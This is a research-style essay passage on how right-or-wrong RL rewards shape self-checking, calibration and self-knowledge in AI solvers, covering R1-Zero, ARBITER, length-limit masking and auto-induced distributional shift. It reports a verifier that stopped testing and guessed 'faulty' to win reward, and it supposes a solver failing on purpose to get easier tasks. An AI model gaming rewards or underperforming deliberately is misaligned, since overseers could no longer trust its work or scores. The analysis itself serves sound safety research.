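DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful test because fixed rules rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but did not ask the model to check anything, and DeepSeek did not first train it on human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

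Self-checking seemed to grow too. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the answers also became much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the finished model with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model its training started from. On 500 mathematics problems, the average length of a correct answer grew from about 620 characters to 4,970. The two reports used different samples, but if DeepSeek counted words per answer, the reflective words may not have become more frequent relative to the rest of the text. The list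 also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long argument. The use of "wait" also jumped at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

Liu and colleagues also showed that self-reflection didn't start with this training. They found a fair amount of it in the base model's answers, using a stricter list of phrases such as "double-check" and "think again" and asking another model to confirm each case. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off with a remark about overthinking and restarts the problem. People often correct themselves in writing, so a model trained on their writing will sometimes do the same.

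Part of the growth in length may come from a flaw in GRPO. The standard version divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. The flaw doesn't easily explain why R1-Zero's correct answers also grew, since the division favours short correct answers over long ones.

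It isn't clear how much the self-checking helped. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a solver may reflect mostly when an attempt is going badly. If so, the checks could have fixed many failing attempts without making the reflective answers more accurate than the others.

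Training on verdicts thus seems to have strengthened the base model's existing tendency to check its own work. A developer who withholds all feedback from the context should still expect a solver trained this way to check its work. This is probably desirable, since a solver that never did so would waste many more attempts.

### Checking an answer without knowing whose it is

A solver can check its work without self-knowledge, just as it can predict whether a program will succeed without knowing who wrote it. For example, it can test the hotel program on an empty list because programs in general often crash on empty lists.

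Training could still adapt the checks to the solver's own weaknesses. Each check uses tokens that could go to other work, so training rewards the solver for checking most carefully where its drafts most often fail. A solver that is bad at dates would learn to recheck dates more than sorting, and an observer could then infer its weaknesses from its behaviour. The solver itself might be unable to state them, like the fine-tuned models that followed a constraint but could no longer list it.

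The reward also gives the solver more reason to compare its answers than to learn its error rate. To choose between two drafts, it needs to know only which is more likely to pass. If its estimates are all 20 percentage points too high, it will still pick the same draft. The actual probability matters when the solver must decide whether to submit a doubtful draft or keep working, especially if it might reach a length limit before it finishes. A length limit in training therefore gives the solver a reason to learn how often it fails, as well as to be brief.

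Researchers could test for self-knowledge by asking a trained solver to predict which programs will pass, using both its own programs and another model's. If the two sets are equally hard to judge, a solver that has learned only to check programs in general should do about equally well on both, while one that has learned its own weaknesses should do better on its own programs.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

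Several results suggest that coarse rewards can leave a solver with a poor idea of its own reliability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If a model gives its best answer a 10% chance of being right, answering earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way.

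Kalai and colleagues also reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the original model gave to the options matched how often they were right. After the training, the match was much worse. The training didn't consist only of right-or-wrong verdicts, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the argument.

Right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to express uncertainty, but they still favor accurate judgments about which answer is more likely to be correct. The training may therefore change what a model reports about itself more than its ability to detect when it is guessing.

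Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this more directly. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters either on a right-or-wrong reward or on a reward that also scored a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. The second reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. An answer with probability p of being right earns most on average if the model states q = p, and the average is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward that scored only the confidence would lack this property, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

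Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on mathematics and another on questions that each came with eight paragraphs, often with one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing. They also trained a separate classifier to read the answers of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards and estimate the chance that each was right.

| Training reward and source of the estimate | Questions on paragraphs: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
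|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated by the model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 points | 56.1% | 0.56 | 39 points |
| Right or wrong, stated by the model | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 72.9% | 0.47 | 26 points |
| Right or wrong, from the separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 points | 72.9% | 0.78 | 10 points |
| Correctness and confidence, stated by the model | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 72.7% | 0.67 | 10 points |

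After training on right-or-wrong rewards, the model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error fell, but mainly because accuracy rose. On the paragraph questions, the error after training was 37 points, the same as for a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 40 points to 46.

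Prompting the same model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on the paragraph questions only to 34 points. The model trained on both correctness and confidence had an error of 9 points even without such reasoning. So in this experiment, models hardly learned to report their reliability unless they were rewarded for it.

A model's weights may still contain more information than the model states. Damani and colleagues also recorded the average probability that the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had assigned to the tokens of its final answer. On the paragraph questions, this average had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than any other measure they tried, even though the model's stated confidence was useless. In mathematics it was only 0.52. So on at least some tasks, the model's internal activity distinguished good answers from bad ones in a way the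 model didn't report. That may be tolerable if the designer worries mainly about what the solver can reason about, since the solver can't easily use information that never reaches its reasoning.

The separate classifier judged the solver's answers about as well as the model trained to state its own confidence when the questions were of the kind both had trained on. It did worse on unfamiliar questions. After training on paragraph questions, its AUROC on these was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model that stated its own confidence. A developer who needs confidence estimates could therefore keep them in the controller and leave them out of the solver's reward, though this would require training and running a second large model.

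The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose would have the opposite effect. They want test instructions to include a confidence target. For example, the model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected gain and loss are both 0.9 points, so the model should answer only above that level. This is sensible for a system that answers people directly, but a solver would learn from the instructions that something grades its answers and that it makes mistakes, and the scoring would reward it for knowing how often. Overconfidence does less harm when a reliable external verifier can catch a confident wrong answer before anyone uses it.

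### A verifier that stopped checking

A coarse reward can also fail to produce a checker when checking is the whole task. Deng and colleagues found this while training ARBITER, the verifier whose diagnoses helped solvers revise contest programs. In one trial run, they rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether the official judge would accept a program.

The reward rose during the run, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. ARBITER could write and run its own tests, yet its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of reviews without tool use rose from 45% to over 70%. The likely reason is that 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a model could be right 85% of the time by calling every program faulty without testing anything.

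Deng and colleagues fixed this by mainly rewarding evidence. In the final version, correctly calling a program faulty earned only 0.05 points, while producing an input that broke the program earned 0.75, with smaller amounts for intermediate steps. This training raised verdict accuracy on their benchmark from 71% to 87% and the share of faulty programs the model broke from 41% to 63%. These gains came from a reward much more informative than a verdict.

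The comparison with a solver is imperfect because ARBITER could earn reward by guessing that other models' programs would fail. A solver has to submit a program that works, so learning only that it usually fails would earn it nothing. But a solver may find other shortcuts, such as recognising a familiar type of task and writing a standard program, which would also make checking less worthwhile.

The trial run also seems to have taught ARBITER how often programs fail overall, but little about how to tell correct programs from faulty ones. Adding an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs had a similar effect. On hard problems, it raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of correct programs that ARBITER accepted from 77% to 63%. The penalty mostly made ARBITER less likely to accept any program. Barkan and colleagues similarly found that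 verdicts in the context made some models more cautious in general.

### Cutoffs in training

Many training systems score a cut-off answer as a failure, so the solver's weights adapt to the limit that hiding the truncation was meant to conceal.

*DAPO* argues that this practice can also punish sound reasoning merely for being long, which gives the model a misleading signal about that reasoning. The paper tested masking, which leaves cut-off answers out of the update, on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Accuracy on a competition test rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable.

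They later added a gradual length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480. A correct answer normally earned 1 point, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens earned half a point. With this penalty, accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. They added each change on top of earlier ones, in a fixed order, so the figures don't show which method is better. But masking is compatible with hiding the limit from the solver, while with the gradual penalty the solver learns roughly where the limit is.

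Under masking, a solver learns nothing from its interruptions and so has no reason to avoid them, a drawback that the theory of safe interruptibility would predict. *VL Norm* (2025) compared masking with the gradual penalty in a small model trained on an arithmetic puzzle. Neither helped, and masking led to the longest answers, probably because it removed the penalty for them.

Deng and colleagues used both approaches at once. They kept attempts that reached ARBITER's token limit in the training data with zero reward, while the training software discarded attempts that took more than 30 minutes. This distinction is reasonable because how long an attempt takes depends partly on how busy the computers are. But the discarded attempts soon became a problem. Over 50 training steps, the median response grew from 22,600 tokens to 29,500, and the share of attempts that the software aborted, nearly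 always for taking too long, rose from 14% to 27%. The zero reward at the token limit evidently didn't prevent this growth.

To solve this, the researchers penalised attempts that were long compared with others at the same task. An attempt lost 0.6 points if it had succeeded, at least a quarter of its group had done equally well, and it was longer than three quarters of the best attempts. Tasks that the model rarely solved carried no penalty. When the researchers applied this penalty continuously, the median response eventually fell to 12,900 tokens and the aborted share to 1%, but ARBITER also broke fewer faulty programs than it had when its responses were somewhat longer. They therefore switched the penalty on for only 20 steps at a time.

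A relative penalty of this kind might suit a solver that isn't meant to know its length limit, because it teaches the solver to be brief where short attempts succeed, without tying the penalty to a fixed number of tokens. The controller could then set the hidden limit well above the usual length and mask the few attempts that reach it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a solver trained this way learns less about its limit.

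A limit can also get back into training through the group average. Suppose a solver makes 16 attempts, of which 6 are right, 6 are wrong and 4 get cut off, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 1. If the average covers only the finished attempts, it is 0, and the updates for right and wrong answers balance. If the software counts each cut-off attempt as −1 in the average and only afterwards masks it from the update, the average is −0.25. Right answers are then 1.25 above the average and wrong ones only 0.75 below, so on balance the update makes finishing more likely. To keep the limit hidden, the software has to leave cut-off attempts out of the average as well. Training would then favour methods that do well when they finish, even if they rarely finish, so the limit needs to be generous.

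When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, both the length and the accuracy of its answers jumped. Many answers had probably been running into the old limit, and an answer that is cut off before its result can't earn the reward for accuracy. The immediate jump suggests that the software limit had been keeping answers short at least as much as anything the model had learned.

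### Routes that depend on the training method

Even a reward that seems to cover only the current answer can teach a model about the effects of its answers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can change their own future inputs. In a simple test, an agent chose repeatedly between an action that gave more immediate reward and one that gave less but improved its situation at the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximize only immediate reward, so it should have ignored the later benefit.

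Whether agents learned to give up immediate reward for a later benefit depended on the training algorithm. Some did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. This outer process compares learners over many steps, so it favours those that improve their own future situation, even though each learner's own training gives it no incentive to do so. Q-learning also produced this behaviour in some cases.

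The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the agents between several copies of the environment. When one agent improves the next situation, another agent gets the benefit, so this behaviour no longer gives the first agent an advantage. With swapping, the agents passed the test.

A solver could face the same incentive if the training software chose its next tasks based on its earlier results. For example, if easier tasks followed repeated failures, a solver could earn more reward over time by failing on purpose. Ordinary training on single answers gives it little reason to do this, but an outer process that keeps the best of several solvers might give it one. To exploit this, the solver would have to behave as if it knew how its outputs affect its later inputs, which is close to the knowledge Byrnes wanted to keep out of his oracle. A developer could apply the remedy by choosing each solver's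 tasks based on another solver's results, or by setting the order of tasks in advance.

The controller can develop the same problem if it contains a model that trains on the solver's success. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to write system prompts for another. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. The writer read records of the other model's attempts at household tasks or simple computer games, then wrote a new prompt. It was rewarded according to how well the other model then did on the same tasks with that prompt. The other model's weights never changed. On most types of task that the writer hadn't trained on, its prompts worked better than those of an untrained writer.

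If the model that writes the feedback is trained on the solver's results, it can fill the solver's context with information about the solver, even when the solver's own training teaches it nothing about itself. If the solver often forgets to check for empty lists, the writer gets more reward for reminding it, whether it writes "the list may be empty" or "you tend to forget empty lists". A developer who wants notes without information about the solver could penalize any mention of the solver or its earlier attempts, or use a writer that has never been trained on the solver's results.
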